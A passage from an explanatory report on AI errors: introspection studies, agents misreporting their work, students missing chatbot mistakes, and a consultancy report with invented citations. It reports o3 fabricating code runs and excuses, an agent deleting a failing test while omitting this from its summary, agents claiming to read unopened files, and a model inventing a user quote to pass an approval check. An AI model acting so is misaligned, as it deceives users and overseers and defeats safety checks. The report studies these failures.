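Training can also hide a model's ability to detect disturbances in its internal states. When Macar and colleagues weakened the mechanism that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model may therefore deny that anything is wrong partly because it has learned to deny having internal states. But if such disturbances are rare in ordinary use, a 7.3% false alarm rate would make most of the model's reports of them wrong, which is the same problem that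 error detectors have.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply to Singh and colleagues. They argue that detecting an anomaly can itself count as introspection if the report depends on an internal change, doesn't rely on the model's output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is therefore partly about the definition of introspection. In their experiment, they injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model to name the position rather than just say whether there had been an injection. Gemma 3 12B was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had selected concepts that the model located well.

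The researchers found two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that affected different parts of the answer. One group affected whether the model reported a change, and the other affected which position it named. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the model usually stopped reporting a position, even if the second group still carried the location. A model can therefore contain the right information and still answer "none".

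Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found an even larger gap between the information in models' activations and what the models report. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models, with up to 15 billion weights, while they answered ordinary test questions. None could report the alterations better than chance, but a probe detected them in two of the models with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. Another model gave the same answer every time, but stated less confidence when Ferrara had altered its activations (AUROC 0.65).

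Zou's models were no larger, so size doesn't explain their better results. The test conditions probably do. Zou and colleagues chose the layers, strengths and concepts that worked best, and they asked the models where the change was instead of whether there was one.

Locating an injected change may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a change into one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and tested whether the model could identify which one. Early in training, a probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of pretraining and the stages that extend it, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But a probe could find the sentence 37% of the time even in a network with random, untrained weights. An injection leaves such an obvious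 trace that a model could learn to report where it is without being able to explain its own reasoning.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) comes closer to testing explanations. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with their own preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines by giving certain weights to noise, price and other features. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. They then asked the model, in separate conversations, how much each feature mattered to the character.

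Partway through training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices only weakly (0.25). With further training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn to make decisions before it can describe them accurately, and it can learn to describe them without being trained to do so.

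The team also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. In the more accurate models, the internal components used for choosing and for describing overlapped more (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the others). Measuring this overlap could eventually help developers find untrustworthy explanations without knowing the true reason for a decision. So far, it has worked only in one narrow setting, with models trained for the purpose.

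### Explanations of errors

None of these experiments asked a model why it had invented a reference or given a wrong birthday, but they make it unwise to accept the answer it would give. A model may detect something unusual and then describe it falsely, as Qwen did when it guessed "apple". Suppose a chatbot withdraws an invented court case and explains that it confused two real ones. It may have been right to withdraw the case, perhaps because of the internal signals that also affect self-checks, but its explanation could still be just a common excuse for a wrong citation.

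Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight small and medium-sized models rate states such as focus from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes that measured the same states. The ratings followed probe readings taken after the question much more closely than those taken before it. Even a question about the length of the previous response shifted the readings by a similar amount. An explanation requested after an error may therefore reflect the model's state after the question, not its state when it made the error.

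Users can test some explanations with Chua and Evans's method. If the explanation is that a remark in the prompt misled the model, the user can start a new conversation, leave out the remark and ask again several times. If the error disappears, the remark probably contributed to it. This tests only causes in the prompt, because a user can't remove a gap or misconception that comes from training.

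## Agents that report work they did not do

A model's claim to have run a program is easier to test than its explanations, because users can't inspect the computation behind an explanation. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, in which Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The model had no tools and so could not run code, but it often claimed that it had.

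In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a long number and, when questioned, claimed "overwhelming statistical evidence" that it was prime. When the user pressed further, o3 said it had checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and displayed the supposed output with running times. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then said that it had typed the number incorrectly, that a clipboard glitch had lost the real prime, and that it could not recover the prime because it had closed the program. In other conversations, o3 said it had run code on a laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer.

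After noticing such claims, the team generated more than 1,000 conversations, using both human testers and AI investigators, and searched them with its own analysis software. It found 71 conversations in which o3 claimed to have used a laptop, and 352 instances of detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. The testers were looking for false claims, so these counts don't show how often ordinary users encountered them. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, made similar claims. The reasoning models generally claimed falsely to have used a code tool more often than OpenAI's GPT models of the time.

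Transluce proposed several causes without testing them. Rewarding correct final answers gives a model little reason to admit that it can't do something. Training with a code tool may also teach it to describe running code even when the tool is missing. A third possible cause is that the software removed o3's chain of thought from the conversation after each reply. When a user asked how it had found the number, o3 no longer had its earlier reasoning, so it was likely to produce a plausible story. This could explain o3's elaborate defence, but not its original claim to have run code.

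OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, but newer models still make the same kind of mistake. In June 2026 Anthropic described a test for it in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos 5. The 500 prompts asked for actions such as running code or reading a file, but the model had no tool to do them with. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the lower score to a greater inclination to attempt an answer. Failures on ordinary requests are probably rarer, because Anthropic built the test from prompts on which another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated.

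### Checking a report against the log

When an agent reports that it ran some tests, a reader can check the report against a log, if the software around the model kept one. That software carries out each command and can record it with its result, so the log doesn't depend on what the model writes afterwards. Checking a factual claim from the model, such as someone's birthday, requires finding a separate source.

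The agent can often reread this record too, so a false report about a test differs from a wrong answer about a fact missing from the training text. In long sessions, however, the software may replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and the agent then has to rely on the summary.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a real session. An agent was removing a feature called auto-commit from a program and had to update the integration tests, which check that parts of the program work together. In its final summary, the agent said that the code now passed the linter (a program that looks for common mistakes in code) and that it had converted the integration tests, including 16 in `resume_test.go`.

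To check the summary, a reviewer can split it into separate claims and work out what the log would contain if each were true.

| Claim in the summary | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The linter passes | A run of the linter after the last edit, with no errors |
| 16 tests in `resume_test.go` are converted | Edits to 16 tests in that file |
| The integration tests are converted | A converted version of every old test that used auto-commit |

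The last claim was false. The agent had failed to convert one test in `resume_test.go` and deleted it. It noted in its reasoning just before the summary that it had removed a failing test, but left this out of the summary. Running the tests again would not have exposed the problem, because a deleted test can't fail. The reviewer has to compare the file before and after the agent's work.

The order of events also matters, because a test that passed before the agent's last edit doesn't show that the finished program works. Some claims can't be checked from a log at all. For example, a log can show that an agent opened a contract, but not that the agent noticed the important clause.

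An agent's false report can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a case from the company's internal use. A check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 passed it by inventing a quotation in which the user asked to bypass the limit. Anthropic found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The check would still be safer if it read the approval directly from the user's messages instead of letting the agent quote it.

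### How often current agents misreport their work

Published rates range from a fraction of 1% to more than half, mainly because the tests count different things.

The lowest rates come from Anthropic's September 2026 card. An automated classifier checked training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that several models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The drop between the two models is more informative than the rates themselves, although Anthropic has since released newer models.

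The same card describes an audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated situations and another scores the result. In this audit, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier Claude models. The scores don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such claims, because Anthropic chose many of the situations to be difficult.

Real sessions give a better idea of what users encounter. Zhang studied 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and Transluce's own work, and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. At that rate, someone who runs 50 sessions a week would encounter about one such report a week, in addition to milder exaggerations.

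Rates are much higher on tasks that involve a lot of reading. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. The agent left some files unopened in two-thirds of the runs. In about four-fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So in about 53% of all runs, the agent skipped files without telling the user.

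Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the documents, and runs with misleading reports missed them almost twice as often as runs that opened every file. Skipping files probably accounts for much of this difference, since an agent can hardly find a defect in a file it never opened. The false report also does separate harm, because the user doesn't know which files still need to be read. Letting agents share the work with helper agents increased the number of files they covered but did not fix the misleading reports.

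This is consistent with Zhang's 2%. Each of these review tasks gave the agent a chance to skip something, whereas many coding sessions involve no long reading list. Zhang also counted only severe cases.

Some newer models describe failed work much more honestly. For the June card, Anthropic took records of coding sessions with clear failures, such as tests that did not pass, and asked models to summarise the work as if they had done it. Some requests began by praising the result. Anthropic made the test harder by choosing sessions in which the original model had given a misleading summary. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), the new model gave dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the sessions were shorter than similar ones in everyday use, and the model was describing mistakes it had not made.

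Models do worse at disclosing where an answer came from. In another of Anthropic's tests, the project already contained the solution to a coding task, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used such an answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Even if the code worked and every statement in the report was true, a user would be wrong to take the result as evidence that the model could solve such problems.

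Results from other tests are mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of its models fabricating information during testing (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). By December, a report had found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (covered in Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Agents that cheat less have less to hide, but their reports may still be inaccurate.

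### Whether an agent admits it when asked

Evidence conflicts on whether models admit to cheating when asked directly. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Anthropic found the opposite in its June tests, which gave Claude models problems whose answers could leak through misconfigured access permissions. When asked, the models that had seen leaked information acknowledged it in the vast majority of cases. The two results come from different tasks, and Anthropic was testing its own models, so neither shows how agents in general respond.

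The models disclosed leaks less reliably without a follow-up question. When the instructions called using leaked information "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention doing so in their final explanation, so a warning against cheating may make a report less complete. Even when the instructions explicitly asked for any leak to be reported, Mythos 5 failed to report it in about 25% of cases.

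A model's activations can also show signs that its report is false. In a chat where it had no way to run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's activations into ordinary language, and the translation described the model as inventing an experiment it had never run.

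This is one example from conversations that Anthropic had already flagged as concerning, and the machine-written translations can be wrong. It fits the earlier finding that probes can detect errors a model doesn't mention. But nobody needs such signals to catch this false report, because the model couldn't have run any code in a chat without a code tool.

### Changing what models gain from a false report

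Some tests now give no credit to work that contains a serious fabrication. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives agents 120 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as reviewing a set of contracts before a company is sold. Three language models grade each document an agent produces against a list of criteria. A separate check compares the document with the source files, and the task scores zero if the document contains even one material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

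The score is the average share of judges who find that a document meets every criterion, after this penalty. The table shows four results from early December 2026.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

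Muse Spark met the largest share of criteria but scored less than half as high as Astra for Law. Developers who want a high score therefore have reason to reduce hallucinations as well as cover more points. Hallucinations are not the only cause of the low scores, because a document also fails if it misses one criterion.

Artificial Analysis checks the finished document against its sources, so it can catch a false statement about a contract. But if an agent opened only 12 of 19 contracts, wrote an accurate document, and then told the user it had read them all, a checker would need the agent's log to find the false claim.

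*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write a report after its answer, listing what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the original answer. Unlike training on stated confidence, this method trains the model's account of its own conduct.

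The argument for this method is that an honest admission is easier than a convincing lie. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. A lie in the second report might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can admit the trick by pointing to it, and the grader can confirm one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If honest admissions earn the reward more than 50% of the time, training favours honesty in the second report.

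Barak and colleagues tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the grader became worse at spotting failures in the answers as training went on. The same grader judged the second reports, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the published example, the model admits that its sentences did not have the word counts on their labels.

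A report of this kind is written after the damage is done, and its fixed format may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In many of OpenAI's tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did better when it read the chain of thought than when it read the second report. In another test, models sometimes admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say they had done so deliberately to avoid a high score.

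The most important limit, reported by Barak and colleagues, is that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction when they had been genuinely confused than when they had done it intentionally. A model that deletes a failing test has a specific act to admit, but one that misunderstands the task, or treats an invented court case as real, can sincerely report that everything is in order.

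## Students and teachers relying on chatbot answers

A chatbot can give a student a wrong explanation without any sign of doubt. Asking it to check the explanation helps little, because models confirm many of their own errors. The student then has to notice the mistake, and the best available experiment suggests that students rarely do.

### Errors planted in a statistics chatbot

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson topics. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot as they liked, along with an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small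 bonus for doing so.

Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made no errors.

Some people may have noticed an error without clicking the button, but the practice scores suggest that most errors misled them. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though such differences would hardly explain a gap of at least 30 points. The errors concerned the same topics as the problems, so an isolated error elsewhere in a course would probably lower a student's marks much less.

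Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict. Other participants, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot's answers were more reliable than their own judgment. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and among people who knew less about statistics beforehand.

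It is hard to rely on checking in education because the person who has to check the chatbot's answer doesn't yet know the subject. Even peer reviewers, who know their subjects, let most untraceable references through.

Some errors are obvious even to a beginner. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of machine-written feedback on statistics exams, describes a question about owning dogs or cats for which the feedback mentioned birds and fish. But in six cases the feedback failed to mention that Spearman's correlation suits ordinal data (ranked categories such as "agree" and "strongly agree"), and a student who is still learning when to use it cannot tell that something is missing.

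Students' impressions of how well they spot chatbot errors are a weak guide to their actual skill. In a course described in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), 7 of 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. The other 11 may be right about themselves, but students usually don't find out about the errors they miss.

### Whether wrong explanations always do harm

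*Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) argues that a fluent but wrong explanation of a rule leaves a language learner worse off than no explanation. That seems plausible, but the results of experiments in mathematics are more complicated.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, another received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received feedback that was always wrong, and a fourth received none. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

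Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

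This result offers little support for using unreliable tutors. A tutor that is always wrong is easier to catch than one that is usually right, as real chatbots are. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is a closer match, and the researchers report no significant learning gain for it, though it may have made a gain that the study was too small to detect.

An earlier experiment by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, also found some benefit from flawed explanations. People who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who saw correct explanations. In a companion experiment, explanations helped most when people had tried the problem themselves first. This may be partly because they could then compare a wrong explanation with their own attempt.

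The harm also depends on how often a tutor is wrong, and the published rates differ enormously:

- In a Turkish school trial covered by The Hechinger Report, an older version of ChatGPT answered only half of the mathematics problems correctly. Its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its method 42% of the time.
- SmartTest, a chatbot for law students that the University of Wollongong describes, gave faulty feedback in 40% to 54% of conversations about problem questions and 6% to 27% of those about short-answer questions. Newer models were sometimes less accurate than older ones.
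- In a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors found factual errors in only 5 of the 3,617 messages that Google's LearnLM had drafted, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

These figures count different things, since a conversation contains many messages. The UK figure also depends on whether the tutors noticed the errors. One of the five drafts contained a single wrong digit that would be easy to overlook, in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9.

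There is very little evidence on whether children catch chatbot errors. The blogger L O L G O P (2026) cites a Stanford review in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that found causal results in only 20 of 800 studies of AI in schools. The closest study, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about what children think makes a chatbot trustworthy. In it, 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots using software that secretly inserted errors when a design was vague.

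Students aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than students aged 14 to 18 did. Some younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the students intended. The comparison is tentative because the two age groups had only 24 and 15 members, but it suggests that a lesson on "trustworthy AI" should start by defining "trustworthy".

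### What people infer from an explanation

Experiments with token probabilities and probes have found that a model often has usable information about its chance of being right, but a student sees only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers.

Researchers first computed a model's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The main experiments involved 301 adults and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

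The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. People's confidence closely followed the stated certainty. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty). The length of an explanation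 is therefore a poor way for students to judge whether a chatbot's answer is reliable.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training on feedback encourages this problem because human raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers.

Wording that matches the model's internal confidence would help. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. Both calibration and discrimination improved.

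But people's own answers to the questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A student who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a textbook or a teacher to find the correct one.

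*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, who could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people without an assistant, yet consulting the assistant made them more confident.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found a related effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that with AI advice the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The drop in "I don't know" answers is itself a loss for teachers, because those answers show where a student needs help.

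### Source links, warnings and signs of doubt

Some of the better evidence is for links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no style questions with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
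|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Source links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, but adding an explanation cancelled almost all of that benefit. Even with links alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, perhaps mainly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers had checked that all the sources were real and relevant.

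People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (70%, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent). One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of them in Brazil. Looking for contradictions is a useful habit for beginners because it requires no knowledge of the subject, but only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained one.

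General warnings have a mixed record. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people received false health information from a chatbot. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information. Nearly half of those offered the button clicked it, and some of them were probably more sceptical to begin with.

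*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective, but it had only 52 participants and did not measure whether they read the disclaimer. By contrast, *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which simple, permanent disclaimers worked. In that trial, highlighting doubtful words or withholding the direct answer made people rely less on the model, but often slowed them down and didn't consistently help them rely on the right answers.

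In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026), 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo used a mathematics tutor with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some students read that Maddox could make mistakes, and the others read only that they should pay attention to his messages. The warned students asked Maddox for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75), but their error rates and working times did not differ significantly from those of the other students. Maddox's hints were all correct, so the trial can't show whether a warning helps children catch a wrong one.

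In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), Tiffany Li's team tested two changes to a chatbot's design. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Expressing uncertainty about every answer does not help learners decide which ones to check, so some may stop using the chatbot.

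Asking for arguments on both sides is more promising. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
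|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| The full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only seeing arguments for and against an answer led people to accept more right answers and reject clearly more wrong ones. However, each group had 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so the drop from 53% to 47% could easily be chance. A student can try this for free by asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer, but the method needs a larger trial before a school builds a lesson around it.

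### What checking can look like in schools

In *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026), Mary McVee, a professor at the University at Buffalo, advises students to open the sources a chatbot cites and check whether they support its answer. This catches fabricated references and misattribution. It helps less with an explanation that cites nothing, such as a worked algebra solution, which a student has to compare with a textbook or test on another example.

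As with court filings, disclosing the use of AI doesn't show whether a student's work is correct, although it may help a teacher decide where to look for errors. Detecting machine-written text doesn't show this either, because students and chatbots can both write true or false sentences.

Teachers are also poor at guessing who wrote a piece of feedback. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each read a feedback message and judged whether an expert, a peer or a language model had written it. They correctly identified the model's messages 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Their guesses were related to the length of the message but had little to do with its quality.

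The same study notes that the EU's AI Act makes teachers responsible for using high-risk AI safely in their classes, so they have to be able to assess what it produces. Teachers have an advantage over students because they usually know the subject. *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026) found that one method of generating pictures for mathematics lessons drew the right number of objects in only 70 of 117 images. Anyone can catch this error by counting the objects. The 24 teachers in the study preferred a method that let them correct a picture after the software had made it.

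Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) warn that AI feedback on language learning can fail in ways that even teachers find hard to detect. A teacher who skims fifty comments for tone could easily miss one that misstates a grammar rule.

Grading needs review as well. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes school teachers who valued an AI system's comments but had to step in when its grades did not match those comments. In the university course with 18 students, the grading software sent uncertain marks to the instructor. This saves time but relies on the model's own report of its uncertainty, so the instructor would not see a wrong mark that the model reported as confident. Instructors could estimate how often this happens by also regrading a random sample of the confident marks.

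That course replaced lectures with weekly closed-book tests. Such tests and oral defences, in which students explain and answer questions about their written work, can both reveal that a student has absorbed a misconception, whatever its source. Neither requires anyone to work out whether a chatbot wrote the essay. However, they reveal the misconception only after the student has learned it, and oral exams take a lot of staff time.

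### Whether students should do the checking

The case for teaching students to check chatbot answers is that they will keep using chatbots after they leave school. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) argues that AI literacy must cover how language models work, why they hallucinate and how to cross-check their output. Schools taught students to check sources long before chatbots existed, and practising on a chatbot's answer may also teach them some of the subject.

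One objection is that checking uses up the time a chatbot saves. In Kim's experiment, source links added only about 11 seconds per question when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, but most people never opened them. Reading every source behind an essay would take far longer, and the student would then have done much of the research anyway. A teacher may consider that a good outcome, but a student who used the chatbot to save time probably won't.

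People may also do worse when they correct a machine's work than when they start from nothing. Brian Hill of the business school HEC Paris had 49 students work on case studies, and in one task they evaluated and corrected ChatGPT's output. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI May Harm More Than Help B-School Students, Study Shows* reports his conclusion that people may sometimes do considerably worse with such help than alone. This was one assignment in one class, so it is weak evidence about other subjects.

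The more serious objection to making every student responsible for checking chatbot answers is that it is unfair, because it demands the most from the students least able to do it. In the statistics experiment, the learners who knew least lost the most when the chatbot was wrong, and those working in a second language reported fewer errors. Lessons in checking might narrow the gap between students, but they might also help the strongest students most.

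*The Yes-Bot Problem* (2025), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, argues that students notice a chatbot's empty agreement when they care about the quality of what they are making. It doubts that elaborate verification strategies are what matters. Motivation probably makes students check more, but participants in the statistics experiment were offered a cash bonus for finding errors and still missed most of them, so wanting to find errors is not enough.

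Tiffany Li suggests that students not use chatbots when first learning a concept, but start using them later, when they know the basics and are preparing for a test. This would leave the first explanation to a teacher or a textbook. Her experiments have not yet tested this timing, but it fits the finding that explanations help most after a student has attempted the problem.

Teachers can do some of the checking for students by reviewing one set of machine-written explanations and giving it to the whole class. In a class of 30, someone who knows the subject then checks the material once, instead of 30 beginners each attempting it. This doesn't work for live conversations, because every student gets different replies. In the UK trial, a tutor reviewed each message before the student saw it, which makes the replies safer but requires a tutor for every conversation.

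## A government report with invented sources

Beginners often know too little to catch a chatbot's mistakes, but professionals can miss them too. In 2025 the Australian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte gave the government a report that cited works that did not exist and quoted words a judge had never written. Deloitte's staff and government officials handled the text before publication, but it was an academic outside the project who found the errors afterwards.

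### The report and its errors

Australia's employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The department wanted to know whether its software worked as intended. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long and cost about A$440,000 (US$290,000), according to the Associated Press (2025).

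Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed to be outside her field. He told the Associated Press he knew at once that either AI had hallucinated the book or it was "the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media.

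Emails later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that on 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked about four works in the footnotes. Two were books that Crawford confirmed she had not written, and the third was an article that did not exist. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. Deloitte answered the same day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only".

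Five days after that assurance, on 27 August, the newspaper pointed out that the report misquoted *Amato v Commonwealth*, a court case about automated welfare debts. The report quoted "Justice Davis" as saying, in paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, that officials need evidence before deciding that someone owes a debt. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders contain neither those paragraphs nor the quoted words. The report also gave the case a 2021 citation, although the judge made the orders in 2019, and that citation leads to an unrelated migration case.

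Rudge considered the false quotation the most serious error, because the government was relying on the report to check whether it was following the law.

### Deloitte's explanation and the corrections

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. But at the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used generative AI for two publishing tasks. It asked a tool to shorten a prepared summary of the *Amato* case, and it supplied draft citations and a source list with an instruction to complete the citations in the right style.

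If this account is right, the false quotation was probably a faithfulness error, meaning that the model added something that was not in the text it was given. Asking the model to complete the citations may have had a similar effect to demanding a fixed number of references, since a model can fill a gap with a plausible but false title or page number as easily as with a correct one.

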